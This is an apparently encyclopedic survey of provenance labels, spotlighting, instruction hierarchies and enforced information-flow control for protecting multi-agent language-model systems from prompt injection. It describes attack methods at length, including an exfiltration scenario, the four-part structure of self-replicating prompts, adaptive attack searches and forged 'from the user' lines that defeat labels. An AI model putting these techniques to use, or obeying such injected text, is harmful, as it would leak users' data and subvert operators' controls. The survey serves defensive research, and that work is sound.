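# Information-flow labels and provenance tags on messages between language-model agents

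## Why messages between agents need a record of where they came from

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents that share a job send each other text, such as summaries, assignments and drafts. An information-flow label, or provenance tag, is a record, attached to a piece of this text, of where it came from or how the system may use it. Similar labels existed in computer security by the 1970s, mainly to keep secret files from people without clearance. Researchers have since adapted them to agents because agents sometimes obey instructions that strangers have planted in web pages and emails. These instructions can also reach agents that never opened the page or email, through messages from other agents.

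### Agents, scaffolds and one stream of text

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid software that joins a model to a memory and a set of tools. A tool is a function that the model can request. Retrieval tools collect information, and execution tools change something, such as by writing a file or sending an email. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, assembles its prompt, runs its tools and passes its messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls the scaffold a harness, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

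A multi-agent system is a group of such agents working on one task. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's definition, which describes several models working together, each using tools in a loop. Often one agent plans and the others act on the plan.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the agent loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The scaffold keeps a list of messages, each with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the task, assistant for what the model wrote, and tool for what a tool returned. On every turn, the scaffold joins the list into a single string and feeds it to the model, which returns either a final response or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the scaffold runs it or declines to, then appends the result to the list.

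The developer's rules, the user's request and text a stranger wrote on a web page all reach the model in one sequence of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. English has no grammar that separates an instruction from a document containing one, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

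Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Someone places an instruction in outside content, and an agent retrieves the content and obeys it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the underlying failure "attribution confusion", meaning that the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from planted ones. Training helps up to a point, but Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures showing that an adaptive attacker in coding environments succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

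### Reader, Planner and Mailer

A system might have three agents. Reader fetches web pages, Planner holds the user's request and assigns work, and Mailer can send email and look up the company's contacts. This arrangement seems prudent because Mailer, the only agent with a dangerous tool, never reads text from strangers directly.

A user asks for a comparison of three suppliers' prices to be emailed to a colleague. One supplier's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the company's contact list to an outside address.

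1. The page enters Reader's prompt as a tool result. At this moment the scaffold knows exactly which website the text came from.
2. Reader writes a summary. It lists prices and delivery times and then, as if this were part of the purchase, notes that the supplier needs the contact list before confirming its quote. These are new sentences, in Reader's wording.
3. The scaffold delivers the summary to Planner as a message from Reader, in the same form as every honest report. Planner adds a step to the plan.
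4. Mailer receives an assignment from Planner, which is where its assignments always come from, and sends the list.

No agent exceeded its permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that allows or denies an agent the use of a resource, and contrasts it with information-flow control, which follows data over a long path. Every gate here worked correctly. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that compound attacks of this sort succeed because each step looks legitimate on its own.

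Signing the messages would not have helped either. A signature would let Mailer's scaffold confirm that Planner sent the assignment and that nobody altered it on the way, both of which are true. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions. The scaffold needs to know what went into the message, which a signature doesn't show.

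That knowledge disappeared at step 2. A conventional program mostly copies and computes, so a monitor can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a model paraphrases, and its summary may not share a single phrase with the page. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes three ways outside text can pass through an agent. Its content can reappear, reworded or not. It can influence a decision without its words reappearing, as when a page leads Planner to call Mailer with a message that quotes nothing from the page. Or it can be stored and take effect in a later session. Searching Mailer's instructions for suspicious wording could catch some cases of the first kind but would be of little use against the second.

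The same problem can arise without an attacker. If Reader misreads a price, Planner has trouble telling whether the figure came from the supplier or from Reader. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes this version of the problem, in which agents pass on claims without their sources and it becomes hard to distinguish what the last agent received from what it added.

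### Single injections and self-replicating prompts

The planted instruction above had to survive two rewritings. The attack would have failed if Reader had dropped the instruction as irrelevant or Planner had left it out of the plan. A self-replicating prompt depends less on luck because it includes an order to pass the prompt itself along.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, break a self-replicating prompt into four parts. The first overrides the agent's own instructions. The second, the payload, assigns tasks to agents according to their roles and tools. The third is a running note that collects data as the prompt moves from agent to agent, and the fourth makes each agent reproduce the whole prompt in its output. For comparison, they built a non-replicating version that only makes the first agent give the second an order. This version had trouble getting past two agents when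 each saw only part of the message history.

If the supplier's page contained a self-replicating prompt, Reader would copy the full text of the attack into its report to Planner, and Planner would copy it into its assignment to Mailer. If Mailer then put the text in an outgoing email, the recipient's own mail-reading agent would face the same attack that Reader did. Lee and Tiwari cite an earlier worm that spread by email from one user's assistant to other users.

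Every infected agent can spread the attack to others. A rule that treats web pages as untrusted protects Reader but not Mailer, which receives its copy of the attack from another agent. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat other agents' earlier outputs as untrusted, along with web pages, files and stored memory. A system that keeps labels can be more selective. It can treat Reader's report as untrusted because it draws on a web page, and still accept a message from Planner that is based only on the user's request.

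### What a label records

In program analysis, data flows from a source, where untrusted or secret data enters the system, to a sink, which is an action with consequences. Reader's web fetch is a source of untrusted data, the company's contact list is a source of secret data, and Mailer's send function is a sink.

An integrity label states how far data may be trusted to influence actions, and a confidentiality label states who may receive it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) frames integrity as the question of which sources influenced the data, and confidentiality as the question of who may observe it. The two labels vary independently. In the example, the supplier's page is public and untrusted, while the contact list is secret and trusted. The email breaks both kinds of rule, because untrusted text influenced it and it sends out secret data.

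The smallest useful ordering of integrity labels has two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write it T ⊑ U, which means that U is the more restricted of the two. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, and the reverse does not hold. When an agent derives something from several inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, the rule that makes it as restricted as its most restricted input:

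T ⊔ U = U

Planner's prompt contains the user's request, which is T, and Reader's summary, which is U. Everything Planner writes next is therefore U, including the assignment to Mailer, regardless of Reader's rewording. The scaffold can apply this rule by recording what went into the prompt, without determining which sentence influenced the model. Security engineers call this taint tracking, which means following data through a system by passing its label on to everything derived from it.

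As Kolluri and colleagues say, the method errs on the side of caution. The label U records where data came from, not whether it is hostile, so the two honest suppliers' prices carry the same label as the planted instruction. Confidentiality works the same way, with public and secret in place of T and U, so anything derived from both a public page and a secret list is labeled secret.

### Denning's lattice and Biba's rules

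The mathematics of information-flow labels dates to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Denning objected that access control governs each immediate access but ignores the paths information can take under a set of permissions. Her model assigns every piece of information to a security class. A flow relation defines whether information in one class may flow into another, and a combining operator gives the class of anything computed from two inputs.

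She then showed that if the flow rules are consistent, a finite set of classes with a lowest member forms a lattice. If information may flow from a to b and from b to c, the rules must also allow it to flow from a to c, or a program could disguise a forbidden transfer by routing it through b. The result of a computation must be at least as restricted as each input, and no more restricted than that requires, so the operator that combines classes is a least upper bound, or join. This structure lets a system check steps one at a time, because a sequence of individually secure steps is itself secure. In a chain of agents, the system can therefore check each handoff separately, provided the labels arrive intact.

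Two of Denning's distinctions apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is between objects whose security class is fixed and objects whose class changes with their contents. Mailer's send function would have a fixed requirement, whereas Planner's prompt changes from trusted to untrusted when Reader's summary arrives. The second is between explicit flows, in which a program copies data, and implicit flows, in which data affects what the program does. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, then b can reveal something about a even when the program skips the assignment. Planner's choice of whether to write to Mailer is also an implicit flow.

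Denning's examples concern secrets getting out. Ken Biba turned to the opposite worry, corruption getting in, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. One of his cases is a database of interstate transportation routes. Many programs may read it and very few should alter it, and a single secrecy level cannot express both requirements. He therefore gave programs and data separate integrity levels, with two central rules:

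- A program may read only data at its own integrity level or above.
- A program may write only to data at its own integrity level or below.

In *Foundations of Computer Security*, a University of Texas lecture, Young explains that the first rule keeps bad information from tainting the program, and the second keeps the program from tainting better information. Another rule in the report lets a program invoke only programs at or below its own level, which would stop a low-integrity Reader from invoking a high-integrity Mailer. Biba's scale reverses the T ⊑ U ordering by putting trusted at the top, but mixed information gets the minimum of its levels, so the outcome is the same.

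Taken literally, the reading rule would forbid a high-integrity agent to open any web page, which would defeat the purpose of most agents. The same report has a looser policy, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Young remarks that only the strict rules stayed influential, but agent security has revived the looser policy. Narisetty and colleagues describe a model whose integrity drops when it reads untrusted text and which may not authorize a high-integrity action afterwards. Biba found the policy's behavior "rather disagreeable". A program can lose the access it needs for its own work by reading low-integrity data, and the only way to recover is to restart it.

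He also sketched a version that keeps labels without using them to block anything. It tracks a "corruption level" for each program and file, so that an auditor can see how far bad data might have spread.

### Labels that a model reads and labels that software enforces

A label on a message between agents can take one of two forms. The first is an origin marker, which is text in the prompt, such as a line stating that the passage below came from another agent. Lee and Tiwari's proposed defense, LLM Tagging, adds such a marker to agents' responses. The marker is in the same prompt as the attack, and it works only if the receiving model takes it into account. In the example, Planner would see a note that Reader's summary drew on a web page, but it might still act on the request for the contact list.

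An enforced label stays outside the model. In the design by Costa and colleagues, each message carries its label in a metadata field, and the scaffold checks labels against a policy before running a tool call. Suppose the policy allows emails to outside addresses only when they are based on trusted data. If Mailer's request to send has the label U, the scaffold refuses it or asks the user to decide, even if the planted instruction has misled both Planner and Mailer.

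Narisetty and colleagues call the two approaches in-band and out-of-band. Costa and colleagues tested their system, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when it had appropriate policies. With the policy checks off, attacks got through even FIDES, which was built around labels.

An enforced label depends on correct assignment at the source and a check on every route to the sink, rather than on the model's judgment. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, a scaffold that trusts all user input will label that text trusted. A model can also misread a trusted request and send the wrong email, which will still be labeled trusted.

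A system can show labels to the model and also enforce them in software. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that sees the labels and policies and takes them into account when planning, so it proposes fewer actions that the software would block. The software applies the same checks even if the model misjudges a label. Such a mistake may waste a step or cause an extra request for approval.

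## Origin markers that the receiving model reads

LLM Tagging, which Lee and Tiwari proposed in October 2024 alongside their self-replicating attack, is about as simple as an origin marker can be. The scaffold writes the sending agent's name in front of each message before it passes the message on. In the supplier example, this would happen:

1. Reader finishes its summary of the suppliers' pages and hands it to the scaffold.
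2. The scaffold puts Reader's name at the start of the text.
3. Planner's next prompt contains the summary with the name in front, so Planner's model can see that another agent wrote it and the user did not.
4. Planner writes an assignment, and the scaffold puts Planner's name in front of that before delivering it to Mailer.

Because software adds the name, Reader can't leave it out, even if the supplier's page has misled it. But the marker names only the last sender, so it omits the supplier's page. When the request for the contact list reaches Mailer, it has Planner's name in front of it. The name is accurate, but Mailer also sees it on every honest assignment. Tagging can correct a narrower confusion between agents and users. Scaffolds often deliver a delegated task to the receiving agent as a user message, and *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that text from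 an untrusted file can gain a user's authority this way.

### Spotlighting, sandwiching and warnings

Most origin markers are older than Tagging and are meant for a single model reading an outside document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, gave the family its name. Spotlighting combines a change to the untrusted text with a notice in the system prompt, which explains the change and forbids the model to obey anything in the text. They tried three versions:

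- Delimiting puts a symbol before the document and another after it.
- Datamarking, which Lee and Tiwari's comparison calls marking, replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the document into a format such as base64, which looks like a string of random letters and digits but which capable models can read.

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an order to forget earlier instructions and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized them without protection, it obeyed the order in somewhat more than half of cases. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. In a question-answering task, the same model obeyed 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests,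 but GPT-3.5 Turbo performed noticeably worse with encoding, and the researchers recommend encoding only for stronger models.

Some advise against using delimiters at all. An attacker who learns which symbols the system uses can put the closing symbol inside the document, so that whatever follows seems to be outside it. Choosing the symbols at random makes this harder. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work at a command line, draws new twelve-character markers for each trial. The study notes that the defense still depends on the agent respecting the policy.

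It is less clear why datamarking works. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers inserted a special token every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of incoming emails. When they varied the design, they found that it worked mainly by interrupting tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a model processes, rather than by helping the model recognize that the words came from outside. The inserted tokens broke up the phrases that trigger an injection but left the rest of the email readable enough to summarize.

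If that holds for spotlighting generally, its results are little evidence of whether models heed information about origin. A name at the front of a message does not break up the text. Datamarking is also lost along a chain of agents. Reader may receive the supplier's page with a mark between every two words, but it writes its report in ordinary prose, so the scaffold would have to mark the report again before Planner saw it.

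Two other defenses in Lee and Tiwari's comparison leave the outside text unchanged. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after that text. *RAISED* (2026) describes an implementation in which the scaffold does this after every tool response, so the prompt gets longer with each call. Instruction defense adds a warning to the system prompt not to follow instructions found in documents. Hines and colleagues used such a warning as their baseline, and it made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier benchmark results in which telling a model which sources outrank others also had little effect. One study it covers found that models respond more to social signs of authority than to the ranking their developers intended.

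All these methods are weakest when the injection resembles the text around it. *PARSE* (2026), which concerns agents in professional fields, rates spotlighting as effective against injections with obvious syntax but finds that it gives no signal when the attack mimics the document. For example, a supplier's remark that it needs a contact list before confirming a quote resembles text in many real business documents.

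### Training models to rank their sources

A marker would be more useful if the model had learned to act on it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program, including those from strangers, with full privileges. It proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The markers here are the role labels that the scaffold already attaches to each message.

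OpenAI's current version has four ranks, with the system first, then the developer, the user and finally tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the most privileged role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

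The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction if some response satisfies it together with everything above it, and ignores the instruction if none does.

In the Planner and Mailer example, the user asked for a price comparison by email. Sending the contact list to the supplier as well doesn't contradict that request, so unless a system rule forbids it, a model applying the procedure literally would follow both instructions. Preventing this requires a further rule. He et al. note that under OpenAI's published Model Spec, tool outputs have no authority to give instructions by default.

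Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning on conflicts of this kind. A second model wrote the low-ranked message, tested it against the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. A short program then graded the final response. Robustness, measured as the share of prompts on which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat quality.

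That is a real improvement, but those people still got past the trained model on about one prompt in eight. Older models that had learned the ranking did much worse. Narisetty and colleagues quote attack success scores of 0.68 and 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, for GPT-4o mini on two sets of existing attacks that had not been adapted to it.

Messages between agents pose a more basic difficulty because the ranking has no place for them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes existing work for tying privilege to a few predefined roles. If the scaffold delivers Planner's assignment to Mailer as a user message, a misled Planner has the user's authority. If the scaffold delivers it as tool output, a well-trained Mailer should decline to follow any instructions in it, including the legitimate ones Mailer exists to carry out.

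### What Tagging did in the Prompt Infection tests

Lee and Tiwari tested their attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using chains of agents and 120 user instructions. They then compared defenses by the attack success rate in chains. They do not restate the setup for the defense tests, so it is unclear which model and chain length each figure refers to.

Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. After Lee and Tiwari devised a counterattack against Marking, 76% of attacks got through.

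Combining Tagging with other defenses worked far better. With Tagging added, attack success was 0% for marking, 3% for instruction defense and 16% for sandwiching. The figures don't explain why Tagging helps so much in combination when it does so little alone. One plausible explanation, at least for instruction defense, is that the model needs both a warning, to give it a reason for suspicion, and a name, to identify which messages the warning applies to. If so, developers who only add names to messages are leaving out the more useful of the two measures.

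These numbers are limited evidence that markers stop infections from spreading, because the success rate doesn't show how many agents the prompt reached. An attack on a chain fails if any agent along the way drops the prompt, so an attack that took over two agents and stopped at the third counts as a failure, the same as one that took over none.

A low success rate for a whole chain can hide a high rate at each handoff. If an attack has to pass k handoffs, and each independently lets it through with probability p, its success rate for the chain is at most pᵏ. The 16% for sandwiching with Tagging would then mean that p was at least 0.40 with two handoffs and at least 0.63 with four. Each added handoff makes an attack less likely to get through a chain, but in a group where each agent talks to many others, the attack can spread even at these rates. If an infected agent writes to five healthy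 ones and each succumbs with probability 0.40, it infects two of them on average, and each of those can infect two more.

Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of agents that talk to one another. The infection followed a logistic curve, spreading slowly at first, then fast, then leveling off as fewer uninfected agents remained. But they report results for Tagging and other defenses only in chains, not in the town.

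The logistic curve itself suggests what to look for in such a run. In its simplest form the number of infected agents I, in a population of N, grows as

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N),

where β is the rate at which an infected agent passes the prompt on when nearly everyone else is healthy. A marker that reduces β delays the outbreak. It does not reduce the final number of infected agents unless β reaches zero or agents recover, for instance because the prompt drops out of their memory. Cutting β to a sixth would make the same outbreak take six times as long. That could be valuable if someone is watching and can shut the system down, and it would be worth little in a town that nobody monitors.

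Another reason to be cautious about the 0% in particular is that Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand. They found a way around marking once they looked for one, but no one has made a determined search for a way around marking and Tagging combined.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of search against twelve published defenses, including spotlighting and sandwiching. They did not test Tagging, and they attacked only single agents.

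In their automated attack, one language model proposes a text to plant, and the target agent's scaffold runs with that text in place. Another model reads what the agent did, scores the attempt from 1 to 10 and comments on it, and the first model uses this feedback to write better versions. The search could query the target up to 800 times for each of 80 scenarios from the office, travel and messaging parts of AgentDojo. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, but Nasr and colleagues report that the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

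That headline figure fits most of the tested models, but not all. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the search found a working attack.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% | 69% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 14 queries with either defense and 13 with none, so the markers hardly slowed the search. Attacks succeeded almost as often against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, as against the original. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack even without a defense, and spotlighting made it harder still. Nasr and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger search budget would succeed against it too.

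They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. In the one scenario used for spotlighting, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without the defense to 43.7% with it, while the share against Grok 4 fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Contestants differ a great deal in skill and effort, so these percentages are a poor measure of the defense. A more informative result is that the same types of attack worked with or without a prompting defense.

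One common type of attack presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's. This explains why sandwiching fails. Reminding Planner that the user wants a price comparison doesn't help if Planner believes the supplier won't confirm its prices without the contact list. A sender's name would have the same problem, since Planner could know that the claim came from Reader and still believe it.

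Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as using delimiter tokens, the version Hines and colleagues had already advised against. The Nasr experiment therefore provides less evidence about datamarking and encoding. Still, Lee and Tiwari's hand-written counterattack on marking gives little reason for optimism.

### Results on newer models, and the case for markers

Nobody appears to have repeated the Tagging experiment on a newer model. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns spotlighting and sandwiching. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added injections to three existing tests of how well agents do useful work. AppWorld has personal-assistant tasks across several apps, VitaBench has customer-service conversations, and Terminal-Bench has command-line work. An attacking model refined each injection over up to 12 rounds. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

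| | No defense | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AppWorld | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Attack success, VitaBench | 45.9% | 20.0% | 24.7% |
| Attack success, Terminal-Bench | 44.4% | 37.8% | 22.2% |
| Score without attacks, AppWorld | 82.5% | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| Score without attacks, VitaBench | 96.0% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Score without attacks, Terminal-Bench | 82.2% | 77.8% | 68.9% |

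Here both defenses usually cut attack success by about half or more, with the clear exception of spotlighting on Terminal-Bench. These results differ from Nasr and colleagues' partly because 12 rounds is a much smaller search than 800 queries. Wang and colleagues also tested injections with a wider range of goals. They found that attacks that altered something the agent would have done anyway, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. In the running example, changing the recipient of the price comparison would probably be easier than getting Mailer to send a separate email.

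Sandwiching is simple, but it lowered the agent's Terminal-Bench score by 13 points when there was no attack. Spotlighting lowered the three scores by 2 to 5 points.

These are again single agents, but *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested teams of agents that answer medical questions together, with injections in the material they read. An instruction to the agents reduced attack success only slightly, and Meta-SecAlign's training barely reduced it and made the answers less accurate. A defense that found and deleted the injected sentences worked much better, reducing attack success to between 4% and 7% on one set of questions. This defense doesn't depend on the agents heeding a marker, because it removes the injection before they read the text.

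The argument for markers is mostly that they are easy to add and need little extra computation. Adding them requires access only to the prompt, so they work with closed models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, spotlighting and sandwiching made no extra model calls and used between 9% and 22% more tokens. A sender's name adds a few tokens to a message. Only a model's developer, or someone else with its weights, can train it to rank its sources. Enforcement outside the model gives a firmer barrier, but someone has to write policies and route every action through a check.

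A marker can stop a good share of careless attacks. Its effect on careful ones depends on whether the attacker can practice. Nasr and colleagues' search relied on seeing how the target responded to each attempt. Someone who plants text on a supplier's page may never see how Planner responded to it, and may not know what markers the scaffold uses. These obstacles offer little protection when the scaffold is a public product, because the attacker can install a copy and practice on it.

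A self-replicating prompt also has more than one chance to succeed. Each agent that passes it on exposes another model to it, with a different surrounding prompt and task, and if one of those models ignores the marker, the self-replicating prompt can spread from there. A marker that halves the success rate would help an assistant that reads one suspicious page a week, but in a busy network of agents it has to work at nearly every handoff to contain the spread.

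## What happens when the marker is weak, strong or forged

LLM Tagging gives the receiving model a name but doesn't advise it on how to use that name. A scaffold could add a warning that the sender is a stranger, and an attacker could respond by adding a false marker. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested both the warning and the false marker on messages sent over A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents from different makers.

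### Han's experiment

The attacker in Han's study is also an agent. It has a valid login for the target's A2A address, so it can send tasks, but it can't run anything on the target's machine. It first asks the target to write a small program and register it as a tool through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. In a second request, it asks the target to use that tool. If the target does so, the program contacts the attacker, runs the commands it receives and sends back a file of fake secrets that Han left on the machine as bait.

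Han ran the attack against three scaffolds: Hermes, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. Han tested each one with five models from Chinese developers: Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.7 Code, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3.

The study compares two labels. The weak label is one line stating that the message arrived over A2A. The strong label, which Han copied from Hermes, identifies the sending agent, marks the message as untrusted and includes a warning not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. A notice in the system prompt repeats the warning. Both labels are origin markers, since no software acts on them. In half the runs, the attacker also began its message by claiming that the text came directly from the user. The scaffold's label still appeared above that claim.

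The experiment tested two labels, each with and without the forged line, on three scaffolds and five models. It ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. An AI judge twice sorted every run into one of four outcomes, and people settled the 7.6% of cases in which its two verdicts differed.

- A, refusal: the model recognizes the attack and carries out nothing harmful.
- B, partial execution: the model does part of what the attacker asked, or fails for a reason unrelated to the scaffold's defenses.
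- C, interception: the model complies, but the scaffold stops the attack, for example by blocking a write to a sensitive file.
- D, penetration: the secrets reach the attacker.

The semantic breach rate is the share of runs in which the model did not refuse:

breach rate = (B + C + D) / (A + B + C + D)

The 1,200 runs ended in 609 refusals, 17 partial executions, 234 interceptions and 340 penetrations, for a breach rate of 49%. An ordinary attack success rate would count only the penetrations, so attacks that a file block had stopped would appear to have been stopped by the label. The breach rate separates the label's effect from the file block's, but it includes many runs in which no secret got out.

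### Weak and strong labels

For comparison, Han ran another 200 attacks on OpenClaw and Claude Code without adding a forged label. Each figure below covers 100 of these runs, 20 for each model.

| | No added label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate, OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% |
| Breach rate, Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% |
| Penetration rate, OpenClaw | 73% | 49% | 18% |
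| Penetration rate, Claude Code | 68% | 32% | 2% |

The strong label reduced the breach rate by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The weak label reduced it by about a quarter as much on OpenClaw and half as much on Claude Code.

These averages hide large differences between models. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max refused every attack that carried the strong label. The breach rate was 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 53% for MiniMax-M3 and 62% for Kimi K2.7 Code. A developer who tested the label only on GLM-5.3 would wrongly conclude that it prevents these attacks in general.

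The figures without a label are less certain than the table suggests. In an earlier study, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) ran the same attack on the same versions of both scaffolds and found breach rates of 61% on OpenClaw and 66% on Claude Code. Against that baseline, the weak label would seem to have made OpenClaw slightly worse. Han lists unannounced changes to the hosted models and a tighter limit on output length in one combination among the possible causes of the discrepancy. According to the earlier paper, OpenClaw also already adds a line stating that a message came over A2A, while the later one treats it as having no label. If the earlier description is right, the OpenClaw comparison is between two weak labels.

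To separate the weak label's effect from drift over time, Han ran 120 more attacks in a single day, switching unpredictably between no label and the weak label. On OpenClaw, the breach rate was 86.7% without the label and 76.7% with it. On Claude Code, it was 73.3% without the label and 56.7% with it. Most of the difference on Claude Code came from GLM-5.3, which refused two of six attacks without the label and all six with it. With 30 runs in each group, neither difference was statistically significant, so the weak label may help a little, but these runs don't establish that it does.

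The evidence for the strong label is better. In the main experiment, it outperformed the weak label by 41 points on OpenClaw and 29 on Claude Code, although Han ran the conditions one after another and left the strong label out of the same-day test. Han's earlier study tested the effect of removing the strong label by replacing Hermes's warning with neutral wording. The penetration rate rose from zero to 60% in 20 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Han had picked that combination because it showed the widest gap between Hermes and the other scaffolds, so 60 points probably overstates the typical effect.

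### A forged line from the user

The next table gives the breach rates with and without the attacker's forged line, again with 100 runs in each cell.

| | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |

On Claude Code, one forged line raised the strong label's breach rate from 13% to 52%, making it no better than the weak label. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the most, complying in 2 of 20 runs without the forged line and 17 of 20 with it. On OpenClaw, the forged line made no significant difference to the strong label. Over all 1,200 runs, forgery's effect on the odds of a breach was about twice as large under the strong label as under the weak one, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.0 times. Han didn't test the forged line without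 any label, so the study can't show whether a label is still better than no label when the attacker adds a forged line.

OpenClaw may have resisted the forged line under the strong label partly because of an accident of wording. The strong label has a slot for the sender's name, which read "remote-agent" on Claude Code. OpenClaw doesn't pass the sender's name along, so Han filled the slot with the word "user", according to the paper's appendix. The forged claim to come from the user therefore appeared directly below a warning about an untrusted agent called "user", which may have made the claim less effective. The weak label has no name slot, and with that label the forged line raised OpenClaw's breach rate from 69% to 86%. Nobody has tested this explanation. Han suggests instead that the scaffolds differ because some of them catch the attack after the model has complied, but that can't explain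 these figures, because they count an intercepted attack as a breach.

The forgery was also very crude. Han wrote one line in advance and used it on every scaffold and model. *ChatInject* (2025) describes a more elaborate forgery that imitates the formatting separating speakers in a conversation, and reports that it succeeds more often than ordinary injections. Nasr and colleagues' automated search suggests that an attacker could gain a lot by revising the text after each failure. The 52% on Claude Code is therefore better read as the result of a crude forgery than as an upper limit.

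### Why a forged origin works

A model could in principle ignore the forged line, since everything below the scaffold's label came from the remote agent. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside several models to find out why they don't reason this way. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which tag surrounded the text. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. Its output for the user role is

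Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t.

Ye and colleagues then took text written in the style of a user and put it inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a fake request. If the models had tracked the tags, Userness would have dropped to nearly zero. In four open-weight models it stayed between 76% and 88%. The models internally represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text from a user, whatever its tag. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

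A plain statement about who is speaking has a similar effect. Ye and colleagues put the same malicious command in 212 templates of surrounding text. Templates that claimed the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts on an agent summarizing a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

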